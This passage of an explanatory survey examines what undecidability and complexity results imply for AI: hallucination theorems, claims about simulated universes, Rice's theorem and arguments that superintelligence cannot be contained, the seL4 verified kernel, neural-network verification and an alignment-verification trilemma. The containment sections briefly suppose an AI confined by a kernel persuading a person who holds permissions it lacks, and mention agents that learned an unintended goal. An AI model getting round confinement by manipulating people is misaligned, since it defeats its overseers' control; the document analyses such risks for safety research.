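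*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of research on hallucination, says that any sufficiently complex system contains undecidable statements, and that these inevitably lead to hallucinations. But a model can correctly answer a question about an undecidable statement. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the continuum hypothesis. If someone asks whether it is true, an acceptable answer is that ZFC can neither prove nor disprove it.

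### Statistical causes of hallucination

The impossibility proofs cannot explain the errors that people see. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, counts letters reliably. Both models are programs, so a limit on all programs cannot explain the difference between them.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, report this example and offer a statistical explanation. They describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and "I don't know" is not an error in their analysis. Their first result is about *base models*, which have only learned to imitate the text they trained on. It compares generating statements with the task of telling valid statements from errors:

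error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that the model could produce. The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the statements are drawn from the training distribution, which contains no errors, and half are errors picked at random. We use the model as the classifier by labelling a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. δ is how much the model and the training distribution differ in the total probability they give to the statements labelled "valid". If δ is small, the model is *calibrated* in this limited sense.

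The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and both of them correspond to errors in the model's output:

- If it labels a tenth of all errors "valid", each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of the model's output.
- If it labels many valid statements "invalid", a calibrated model must put a similar amount of probability on statements below the threshold. Valid statements can take up at most |V|/|E| of this probability, so most of the rest goes to errors.

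Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, and no pattern helps a model work out a date that is missing from its training data. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen only once is a good estimate of how much a sample has missed altogether. This method of estimation goes back to Turing.

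This prediction applies to calibrated models and does not make hallucination inevitable in general. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that answers questions stored in a database, does well-formed sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates, even though the halting problem and every other limit on programs apply to it. However, it is too limited to be much use as a general assistant. Kalai and colleagues also cite results showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or miss part of the range of valid ones.

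Developers train base models further, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after this training because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were scored this way. They propose stating a penalty for mistakes in the instructions. With a penalty of nine points, for example, a guess that has probability p of being correct scores p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is better than the zero for "I don't know" only if p is above 0.9. The explanation is plausible, but the argument shows only that the tests reward guessing, not how much hallucination this causes.

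Suzuki and colleagues reply more directly to the diagonal proofs. They strengthen the result of Xu and colleagues by showing that there is a single set of acceptable answers for which *every* model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. (No program can compute such answers, since that program would be a model that never hallucinates.) They also prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable training method, the probability of a hallucination can still be made as small as we like. Both results can hold because infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, a model could be wrong on every question longer than a million characters without anyone noticing.

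This shows that we can't infer how *often* a model hallucinates from the diagonal argument. It is less reassuring about real models, because the theorem assumes nothing about the structure of language and may require more data than anyone could collect. Even with only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters.

Much of the disagreement is about what "hallucination" means. Kalai and Santosh Vempala used another definition in earlier work. According to *Innovation* (2026), a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates under that definition exactly when it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

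| Work | What counts as a hallucination | Can a model avoid it with "I don't know"? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | any difference from the one correct output | only if that is the correct output |
| Banerjee and colleagues | a false statement, or a true one that the training data cannot verify | the proof assumes that the model makes the statement |
| Kalai and colleagues | a plausible falsehood | yes |
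| Suzuki and colleagues | any output outside a set of acceptable ones | if the set includes it |

### Does undecidability rule out a simulated universe?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, apply the theorems to the universe. Their argument has four steps:

1. A theory of quantum gravity, from which space and time should emerge, is a consistent formal system with a finite list of axioms and enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem.
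2. The theory therefore leaves some truths unproved, and these correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. Tarski's theorem prevents it from defining its own truth, and Chaitin's theorem prevents it from settling very complex sentences.
3. A complete account of reality must therefore include a truth predicate from outside the theory, with axioms that no program can list.
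4. A simulation is an algorithm, so it cannot reproduce this extra component. The universe is therefore not a simulation.

Nobody has a finished theory of quantum gravity, but one could well pass the four-part test. The first problem is at step 2. Gödel's theorem would give an undecided sentence about natural numbers, such as the one expressing the theory's consistency. The paper says that such sentences correspond to black-hole states but does not derive this. It also defines the theory's true sentences as those true of the natural numbers, which makes no sense for a sentence about a black hole. The claim about complex sentences is the misreading of Chaitin's theorem described earlier, since "x = x" is provable however complex x is.

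A physicist may also be able to measure a quantity that a physical theory does not determine. *Quantum collapse as undecidable proposition in an Everettian multiverse* (2024) points out that physics is never just a system of symbols, because procedures such as measurements give its terms their meaning.

Undecidable problems in physics give Faizal and colleagues better support. For instance, no program can decide, for every quantum system of a certain kind, whether raising it from its lowest state takes some minimum amount of energy. The proof encodes the halting problem in the system. But questions like this are about infinitely large systems or unlimited stretches of time, and a simulation does not have to answer them to calculate what happens next.

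Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, makes this objection with John Conway's Game of Life. The game runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. No program can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will ever settle down, but a short program can calculate every step. The Game of Life is a simulated universe with undecidable questions about its future, so such questions do not show that a universe cannot be a simulation. Redden describes the comment as a personal project, but the counterexample is easy to check and refutes the inference.

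Steps 3 and 4 add little. Faizal and colleagues define their theory to include a non-computable component, say that the universe is the product of this theory, and conclude that no computer can simulate the universe. They think that anyone could have access to such a component because of the Lucas–Penrose argument, which fails for the reasons given in the previous section.

As Redden says, ruling out a simulation would require evidence that some physical process does what no Turing machine can do, such as solving the halting problem. Redden suggests that the Church–Turing thesis is why nobody has shown such a process to be possible. But the thesis is about what people or machines can do by following step-by-step instructions. Whether nature contains anything more powerful is a question for physics.

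## If no program can check every program, can an AI system still be verified?

No program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do, including whether they are safe. Engineers have still proved strong safety properties of real software. This does not contradict Rice's result, because they did not need a method that works for every program. The result therefore does not imply, as several authors have inferred, that nobody can verify an advanced AI system.

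### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial *semantic* property. A property is semantic if it depends only on the output a program gives for each input. "Outputs 0 on every input" is semantic, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not, because two programs with the same outputs can differ in length. A property is *trivial* if every program has it or none does.

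The proof turns a program that decides the property into one that solves the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program C decides some non-trivial semantic property.
2. Consider a program that runs forever on every input. We may assume that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead, which C also decides.)
3. Since the property is not trivial, some program q has it.
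4. Given any program p and input w, write a new program p′. On input y, p′ first runs p on w, ignores the result, and then runs q on y.
5. If p halts on w, p′ gives the same outputs as q and so has the property. If p does not halt on w, p′ never gets as far as running q, so it runs forever on every input and lacks the property.
6. C's answer about p′ therefore reveals whether p halts on w. No program can do this for every p and w, so C does not exist.

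A safety property is a claim that a program never does some specified thing, such as opening a valve, on any input. The same construction works if q is a program that immediately opens the valve, since p′ then opens the valve if and only if p halts on w. So no program can decide whether any given program is safe in this sense.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every case, but does not rule out deciding particular cases. For example, anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is "print 'hello'" never opens a valve.

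### Safe programs that a theory cannot prove safe

Rice's theorem also limits proofs. Take a sound, effectively axiomatised theory T that can express sentences of the form "program p is safe", where "safe" means that p never opens the valve. Suppose T proved all the true ones. We could then decide whether any program p is safe by running two searches in parallel:

- Go through T's theorems, looking for "p is safe".
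- Run p on every input, a few more steps at a time, looking for a run in which it opens the valve.

If p is safe, the search through the theorems succeeds, by assumption. If p is unsafe, the search through the runs succeeds. T's theorems are true, so the two searches never give conflicting answers. Together, they would decide whether any given program is safe, which is impossible. So for every such theory T, there is a safe program that T does not prove safe.

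For ZFC, one example is a program that searches ZFC's theorems for 0 = 1, like the Turing machine described earlier, and opens the valve if the search succeeds. Anyone who trusts ZFC has good reason to trust this program, and a somewhat stronger theory proves it safe.

A more practical problem is that even when T proves a program safe, the proof may be extremely long. If T contains Q, no computable function of a program's length gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest safety proof. Suppose there were such a limit. A program could then try every proof up to that length to find out whether T proves a given program safe. Let r be a program that runs this check on itself, opens the valve if it finds a proof, and stops if it doesn't. If r finds a proof, T has proved an unsafe program safe and is not sound. If r finds no proof, it stops, and T can prove that r is safe by working through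 r's calculation, so r should have found a proof.

### Can a superintelligence be contained?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; revised journal version, 2021) applies the halting problem to AI systems far more intelligent than any human. It considers two tasks. Harm(R, D) has to determine whether program R would harm people when given input D, which may describe the state of the whole world. Control(R, D) has to block R if it would harm people and let it run otherwise.

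To show that no program can perform the first task, they define a program called HaltHarm. Given a program T and an input I, HaltHarm runs T on I in isolation and then harms people. It harms people if and only if T halts on I, so a program that computed Harm could be used to solve the halting problem. Since Control depends on Harm, they conclude that containment is impossible too.

The proof about Harm is correct, and it repeats the valve argument with a different forbidden action. But the conclusion about containment depends on Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, which requires control to let every harmless program run. If the proofs are right, a guard that blocks every program without a safety proof never lets a harmful one through, but it fails this definition because it also blocks some harmless ones.

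The proof is also about all programs, whereas the title is about superintelligent ones. To connect them, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program and that its language includes a harmful operation. These assumptions are not enough, because a computer that can simulate any program but whose only output is a small screen never opens a valve, whatever it simulates. For some programs R, no algorithm can decide for every input D whether R opens the valve. One such R runs whatever program it finds in D and opens the valve when that program halts, but nobody has to build an AI system that way.

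A harm checker would not have to simulate R, though they also argue that it would. If R's code has no instruction that can reach the valve, the checker can establish this by reading the code.

The 2021 paper sets aside formal verification, the field that proves programs correct, because its methods apply only to restricted classes of programs and inputs. A superintelligence would use a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. The theorem does not show that proving anything about such a system is too hard, though it may well be. The paper also concludes that we will at best have some positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. But a checker can avoid ever approving a harmful machine by rejecting every machine it cannot prove safe.

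The paper illustrates how hard containment would be in practice with about 40 five-state Turing machines that nobody had then proved to run forever. The 2024 proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value has since settled the question for every five-state machine, but the halting problem remains undecidable in general.

Fox objects to a different claim in the 2021 paper, that Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether a machine is superintelligent. If intelligence depends partly on speed, as Fox suspects, two programs with the same outputs can differ in intelligence. Intelligence is then not a semantic property, so Rice's theorem does not apply. This objection does not show that intelligence is decidable, since many non-semantic properties are undecidable too. It also does not affect the proof about Harm, because that proof uses the halting problem directly.

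### Do systems that always halt avoid the problem?

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can tell whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but they stress that this limit concerns arbitrary systems. They propose starting from components proved to have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This produces infinitely many systems, each guaranteed to have the property. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, correctly concludes from Rice's theorem that the lack of a general method does not rule out constructing a provably aligned AI.

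Their more specific proposal is to build only systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications. An agent that calls a network in a loop may run forever, so they would add a counter that stops it. If the inputs are all L bits long, one can run the system on all 2^L of them and have a "judge" program determine whether each output is acceptable. In practice this is impossible even for short inputs. A 100-character message at eight bits per character is 800 bits long, and there are more than 10^240 different inputs of that length.

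Halting is not enough by itself, however, as Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, had already shown. In their example, a robot has to decide whether to detain an engineer whose railway software may contain a hidden instruction that sends a train towards people working on the track. She promises that the software always halts, in a time proportional to the length of its input. The robot still has no method that works for all such software:

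1. Take any program p and input w, and build them into a new program s.
2. On an input of n characters, s runs p on w for n steps. If p halts within that time, s carries out the malicious instruction. Otherwise it stops.
3. So s always halts quickly. But it carries out the instruction on some input exactly if p halts on w, so a robot that could always judge such software correctly would solve the halting problem.

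Therefore, always halting and having a limited input length together make the properties decidable. The preprint makes the stronger claim that making halting decidable is enough to make other properties decidable.

Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that does not require checking every input in advance. The judge examines each output as the system produces it and replaces any unacceptable one with a fixed harmless output. This works for inputs of any length, provided the system and the judge both halt, but the guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy. A judge can easily check whether a command is on a list of permitted commands, but predicting whether advice will eventually hurt somebody is much harder. Melo and colleagues assume that a suitable judge exists and acknowledge that defining one is the main difficulty.

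### Finite memory

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle the halting problem is solvable for any one of them. A computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states. If it runs without input for more than 2^M steps, it must have been in the same state twice, and it will go on repeating the steps in between. We can therefore find out whether it ever halts by running it that long. If it accepts inputs, we can instead search all the states it can reach under any series of inputs.

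Even 34 bytes of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* suggests making systems halt within a "tractable" limit, such as 2^80 steps, to avoid dealing with the 2^1,000,000 states of a one-megabit memory. But 2^80 steps would still take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

A machine can check a computer with M bits of memory using roughly twice as much memory. It simulates the computer and uses a counter of about M bits to tell when 2^M steps have passed. Melo and colleagues argue instead that the checking machine must be much larger, that checking it requires a larger one still, and so on. The method is useless in practice because simulating up to 2^M steps takes too long.

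A proof can cover every state of a program without visiting each one. Suppose a program sets a 64-bit counter to 0 and repeatedly adds 2. It passes through about nine billion billion states before it returns to 0. To prove that the counter is never odd, we only need to show that 0 is even and that adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, including when the counter overflows. Evenness is an *invariant* of this program, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Finding a suitable invariant is usually the hard part, and no method can always find one, since that would again decide safety, but an engineer can design a program with an invariant in mind.

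### All finite hardware, and systems that modify themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues. He agrees that an exhaustive search can check one fixed finite system, although he says the worst cases are probably intractable. But he argues that an AI system that rewrites itself could end up in any finite configuration, so a useful guarantee has to cover all of them.

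He then appeals to Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the first-order sentences true in every finite structure. The proof describes a machine's operation in a sentence that is true in some finite structure exactly if the machine halts. A program that listed the sentences true in every finite structure could therefore also list the machines that never halt, which is impossible.

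This theorem, like Rice's, rules out a single method for all sentences, but we can still prove a particular sentence for all finite structures. For example, a short induction proves that when any finite number of things stand in a line, one of them comes last, which is a first-order sentence about orderings. Programmers similarly prove that a sorting program works for lists of every length. If we need a guarantee only for computers up to some fixed size, the number of possible configurations is finite, though enormous.

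Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a fixed rule that turns any program into its next version. He proves that, for certain rules, no program can always determine whether a given program keeps its status as safe or unsafe when the rule is applied. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property "keeps its status under this rule". His assumption that a program that never produces output is unsafe excludes safety properties in the sense used here, since a program that does nothing never opens a valve. A small change to the proof covers them too.

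It does not follow, as he concludes, that a lasting guarantee is available only once a system has stopped changing what it computes. A counterexample meets all his conditions. Call a program safe if it always gives a number as its answer and never answers 0. The rule for self-modification depends on the program's answer to input 0. If that answer is an even number n, the next version answers n + 2 to every input. If it is odd, the next version answers 0 to every input. If there is no answer, the next version never answers either. Some safe programs become unsafe under this rule, such as one that always answers 3. But a program that always answers 2 becomes one that always answers 4, which becomes one that always answers 6, and so on. The program never stops changing what it computes, yet a one-line induction proves that every version is safe.

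His theorem about practical checking applies to fewer checkers than he claims. He shows that for every checker that examines only a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, there is a sequence of unsafe systems that the checker approves at every stage. This is a correct and important point about testing. But he also says that any checker that finishes in finite time must be restricted in this way, which is false, because a checker can read the code. The proof about the even counter, for example, covers more steps than anyone could test.

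For the same reason, it does not follow that a supervisor has to be as capable as the system it supervises. A program that checks proofs can be far simpler than the person or AI that finds them. Gumbau Mezquita considers requiring an AI system to supply a proof before each action, and grants that the checker could then be fast. His complaint is that the system could not take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. That is a real cost, but it makes the system less useful rather than less safe. (If the system wants to replace itself with a successor that reasons as it does, it also runs into Löb's theorem, which a later section explains.)

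His argument from Gödel is mistaken about PA, which is a first-order theory. He writes that first-order logic "does not contain PA" and that describing the natural numbers therefore requires *second-order* logic, which can also quantify over sets of numbers and has no complete system of proof. The confusion seems to arise because elsewhere in the paper he uses "PA" for the natural numbers themselves, together with addition and multiplication. Like every first-order theory of the natural numbers, PA has unintended interpretations, but it can still prove a great deal about the natural numbers, including that many programs are safe. His conclusion that any consistent, effectively axiomatised theory containing PA is incomplete still holds, but the mistake undermines his explanation, since incompleteness arises within first-order theories and does not depend on moving to a stronger logic.

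### Verifiers that reject some safe programs

Gumbau Mezquita presents his results as a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound, complete and fast all at once. A *sound* verifier never passes a program that breaks its specification, and a *complete* one passes every program that meets it. For safety properties of arbitrary programs, even a slow verifier cannot be both sound and complete if it must always give an answer.

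Either one is trivial to achieve separately. A verifier that rejects everything is sound, and one that passes everything is complete. Useful verifiers are usually sound and incomplete. Suppose that the specification forbids division by zero and that the verifier puts each quantity into one of five categories: positive, negative, zero, at least zero, or unknown. Let x be any whole number:

| Instruction | What the verifier can work out | Verdict | Actually safe? |
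| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 / (x² + 1) | x² is at least 0, so x² + 1 is positive | pass | yes |
| 10 / (x² − x + 1) | x² is at least 0 and x is unknown, so the result is unknown | reject | yes |
| 10 / (x − 5) | unknown | reject | no, if x is 5 |

The second instruction is safe because x² − x is never negative for whole numbers, but the verifier's categories are too coarse to show it. The programmer can use a more precise verifier, supply a proof, or add an instruction that skips the division if the divisor is zero. The last option takes almost no extra work and makes the program easy to verify.

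Refinement cannot remove all such false alarms. Melo and colleagues use the same trick as Panigrahy and Sharan, a program that misbehaves if and only if the verifier passes it. A sound verifier has to reject this program, which then behaves well. But nobody needs to run a program like that. If developers are willing to rewrite what the verifier rejects, incompleteness means extra work and perhaps some loss of performance, but soundness still protects the users.

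Englert and colleagues recommend something similar despite their impossibility result. They want producers of intelligent machines to provide a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. The regulator no longer has to solve an undecidable problem, because the producer has to find the proof and can change the software if there isn't one.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known software of this kind is seL4, an operating-system kernel developed in Sydney. The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code does only what its specification allows. The specification describes mathematically what each request to the kernel may do. The proof uses an intermediate model that is more detailed than the specification. It shows that the model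 allows everything the code can do, and that the specification allows everything the model can do. If the proof's assumptions hold, then the kernel never crashes, never writes past the end of a block of memory, and always finishes handling a request.

| Part of the project | Size or effort |
| --- | --- |
| C code | about 8,700 lines |
| Assembly code | about 600 lines |
| Proof | about 200,000 lines |
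| Designing and writing the kernel | about 2 person-years |
| Proving it correct | about 20 person-years, including 9 on tools and methods that others could reuse |

The proof is more than twenty times as long as the code. The team estimated that a similar proof for another kernel would take about six person-years, because the tools now existed. While verifying the C code, the team found more than a hundred bugs that testing had missed.

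C is a general programming language, so Rice's theorem applies to C programs as a class, but Klein and colleagues had to verify only one program. They wrote it with the proof in mind and avoided features of C that would have made the proof harder, such as "goto" instructions and calls where the function is determined only when the program runs. Most of the proof establishes invariants like the one about the even counter, but far more complicated.

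The 2009 proof took for granted the compiler that translates C into machine code, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, the handling of the processor's caches, and the hardware. A later proof covered the translated machine code for one type of processor, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted there. Other gaps are harder to close. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre attacks, which extract secrets from the traces a processor leaves when it guesses which instructions to run next. The kernel's correctness proof does not cover such leaks because its model of the hardware does not include them. The specification may also fail to capture what people want. Finally, the proof relies on the consistency of the logic in which it is written, which Gödel's theorem shows that logic cannot prove for itself, but this is surely the least doubtful of the assumptions.

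In 2011 the team added a proof that a program running on a suitably configured seL4 system can change only the data it has permission to change. This holds for every program, including one that can simulate any other and whose behaviour nobody can predict. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. Even if that is right, we may still be able to prove that the system never alters a particular file, because the kernel blocks unauthorised changes when a program attempts them and does not need to predict the attempts.

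A guarantee like this is much weaker than "will not harm people". An AI system confined by seL4 could still write a persuasive message to someone who has the permissions it lacks, a risk that Alfonseca and colleagues also discuss. Proving that the system itself behaves well would require a specification of good behaviour and a way to reason about its code. seL4 had both because people wrote it as a small program that could be verified. A large neural network gets its billions of numerical parameters from training, and nobody chooses them to make a proof possible.

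## What makes neural networks hard to verify in practice?

An ordinary neural network always halts, so the halting problem does not arise. If the inputs are bounded, a program can in principle decide whether the network ever breaks a precisely stated rule. In practice, the calculation can take far too long, and nobody has precisely stated many of the rules people care about.

### Checking a small network by hand

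Many networks use units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two such units and two inputs, x and y, which can be any numbers from −1 to 1:

output = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y)

Suppose the specification is that the output never exceeds 2. Testing cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many inputs. But each unit is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it outputs 0. That leaves four cases:

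| x + y | x − y | Output | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| at least 0 | at least 0 | (x + y) + (x − y) = 2x | 2 |
| at least 0 | negative | x + y | 2 |
| negative | at least 0 | x − y | 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

The output never exceeds 2 in any of these cases, so the network meets its specification. In larger networks, each case is still a linear problem that standard methods solve quickly, but verification becomes hard because the number of cases can double with every extra unit. A network with 300 units has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

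Verifiers avoid most of these cases by trying rougher calculations first. Since x + y and x − y are each at most 2, each unit outputs at most 2, so the total is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak, because it ignores that x + y and x − y cannot both be 2.

A sloping line gives a better limit. For t between −2 and 2, ReLU(t) is never above t/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives x + 2, which is at most 3. That is still too high, so the verifier splits the first unit into its two cases. If x + y is negative, the first unit is off and the total is at most 2, whatever the second unit's output. The verifier has to split the second unit only if x + y is at least 0. It therefore examines three cases instead of four, and in a large network the reduction in cases can be enormous.

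This method is called *branch and bound*. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that rough calculations of this kind can make stupid mistakes but work well in practice.

### How hard is the worst case?

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks, with a proof that it is *NP-complete* to determine whether some input within given limits makes a network's output violate a given linear condition. If someone supplies the right pattern of on and off units, a computer can quickly confirm the violation. But no known method for finding that pattern avoids exponential time on the worst networks, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In 2021 Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single layer of ReLUs.

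The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let each input be 0 for "false" or 1 for "true". The unit

ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

outputs 0 if the statement "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" is true, and 1 if it is false. A network with one such unit for each statement can add up how many are false. To exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1, it also computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for every input x, which is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input that makes both totals 0 is a solution to the puzzle. Finding out whether such puzzles have solutions is a standard NP-complete problem.

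Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that verifying the safety of an AI system's behaviour is *coNP-complete*, the corresponding kind of hardness for proving that no violation exists. Yao concludes that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe, and that no system can be both "AI" and "safety-critical". But a worst-case result is weak evidence about how hard any particular network is to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a test with 100 networks that encode random puzzles with up to 100 variables, in which four verifiers each solved all 100 cases.

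The competition also includes ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Early attempts to check their ten safety properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 test cases within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

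### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, and the competition grew to eleven teams in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound with sloping lines like the ones above. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (94%), meaning that it either proved the specification or found a counterexample within the time limit.

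| Networks | Parameters in each | Cases the winner solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Image classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

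The overall rate slightly overstates how well the verifiers do, since almost a third of the cases concern the tiny sentence classifiers. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The specifications for VGGNet16 range from changes to one pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values, and when the allowed change is small enough, most units stay on or stay off, so there is little to split. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters but are much harder for the winning verifier. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, use exponentials and multiply together quantities that each depend on the input, so splitting ReLUs does not make them linear. For the traffic signs, all 36 solved cases were counterexamples, so no tool proved any specification.

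Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases. That may be a real advance, but this test would rarely reveal a false proof, because its designers had removed the cases where a standard attack found a counterexample. The organisers counted ten of ACT's answers on other tests as incorrect.

Networks can be trained to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One test uses networks trained to classify small pictures correctly even if every colour value changes by up to 8/255. The standard version classifies 57% of unaltered pictures correctly, while ordinary networks score above 95%. α,β-CROWN can prove that the standard version stays correct under every such change for 35% of the pictures.

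Developers of the leading closed language models do not publish the models' sizes, but Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and over ten million times as many as the vision transformers. Work on verifying such models has barely begun. Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 preprint that, judging by its title, is only a step "towards" a method for verifying large GPT models.

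Even a correct proof may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. Most verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but computers round, and the rounding depends on the hardware and the order of operations. An output very close to the permitted limit can therefore fall on either side of it. Verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that counted as incorrect. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

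### When undecidability returns

Statements about ReLU networks remain decidable even when the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Such statements can be written using addition, multiplication and order on the real numbers, and Tarski's decision method can settle any statement of that kind. Decidability is no longer guaranteed if the number of inputs is unlimited as well as their size.

In 2023, Sälzer and Lange proved in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* that no program can determine, for every such network and specification, whether some graph produces an output that meets the specification. These networks work on graphs, such as molecules, with atoms as points and bonds as connections. Each point repeatedly updates its numbers using those of its neighbours, and the network can then combine all the points into one output for the whole graph. The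 proof uses graphs that encode proposed solutions to an undecidable puzzle. The network checks the encoded solution, so it accepts some graph exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

This requires graphs of unlimited size. The problem becomes decidable if the network instead classifies a single point and there is a limit on how many neighbours a point can have. After three rounds of updates, for example, a point's numbers depend only on points at most three steps away. Only finitely many arrangements of those points are possible, and a program can check the network on each one as it would check an ordinary network.

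Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Lange reached a similar conclusion in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2025) about transformers that read a text and accept or reject it. No program can tell, for every such transformer, whether it accepts at least one text. The proof needs texts of unlimited length and arithmetic precise enough to track positions in them. If the arithmetic uses a fixed number of digits, the problem becomes decidable in the cases they studied, though the worst of these still need exponential time.

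Limiting the length of the text also makes the problem decidable, because there are only finitely many possible texts, though far too many to check one by one. But an agent that can run indefinitely and store unlimited notes is a general program, so Rice's theorem applies to such agents as a class.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, combines several of these limits into one theorem. An AI system is *aligned* if it reliably pursues the intended objectives. The theorem states that no procedure for certifying alignment can have all of these properties:

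- Soundness: it certifies only aligned systems.
- Generality: it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers all possible inputs.
- Tractability: its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system.

For each pair of properties, the paper has a lemma showing that a procedure with both cannot have the third. The lemmas are logically equivalent, since each means that no procedure has all three properties. Proving one would therefore be enough, although Agarwal presents them as three independent barriers. The lemmas rely on conflicting assumptions about alignment.

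The lemma that excludes tractability relies on Katz's result and Rice's theorem, which are about what a system computes, so it must treat alignment as a property of behaviour. The lemma that excludes generality assumes that two networks can give the same output for every input even though one is aligned and the other is not, which makes alignment depend on internal structure. No property can satisfy both assumptions, but the main theorem requires both, so as stated it applies to no definition of alignment.

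The evidence for the assumption about internal structure mostly concerns networks that agree on their *training data*. In one experiment, researchers trained agents on a video game in which a coin was always at the end of the level. The agents learned to run to the end, and did so even when the coin was somewhere else. During training they were indistinguishable from agents that had learned to get the coin. But the two kinds of agent behave differently on levels where the coin has been moved, and those levels are also inputs.

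The lemma's proof has a further problem. Agarwal considers networks that differ only in ways that leave every output unchanged, such as the order of their units, and argues that a sound verifier must give them the same verdict because they perform the same computation. This is reasonable if alignment depends only on the computation, but the lemma denies that it does. If alignment depended on internal structure, a verifier could inspect that structure and give different verdicts. The proof also never uses the verifier's running time, so if it worked, it would rule out slow verifiers too. Yet Agarwal says elsewhere that a slow verifier can be both sound and general.

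It can make sense to look inside a network. Its structure may help predict what it will do on untested inputs, or how further training will change it, since two networks with identical outputs may change differently. But in both cases the aim is to learn about behaviour.

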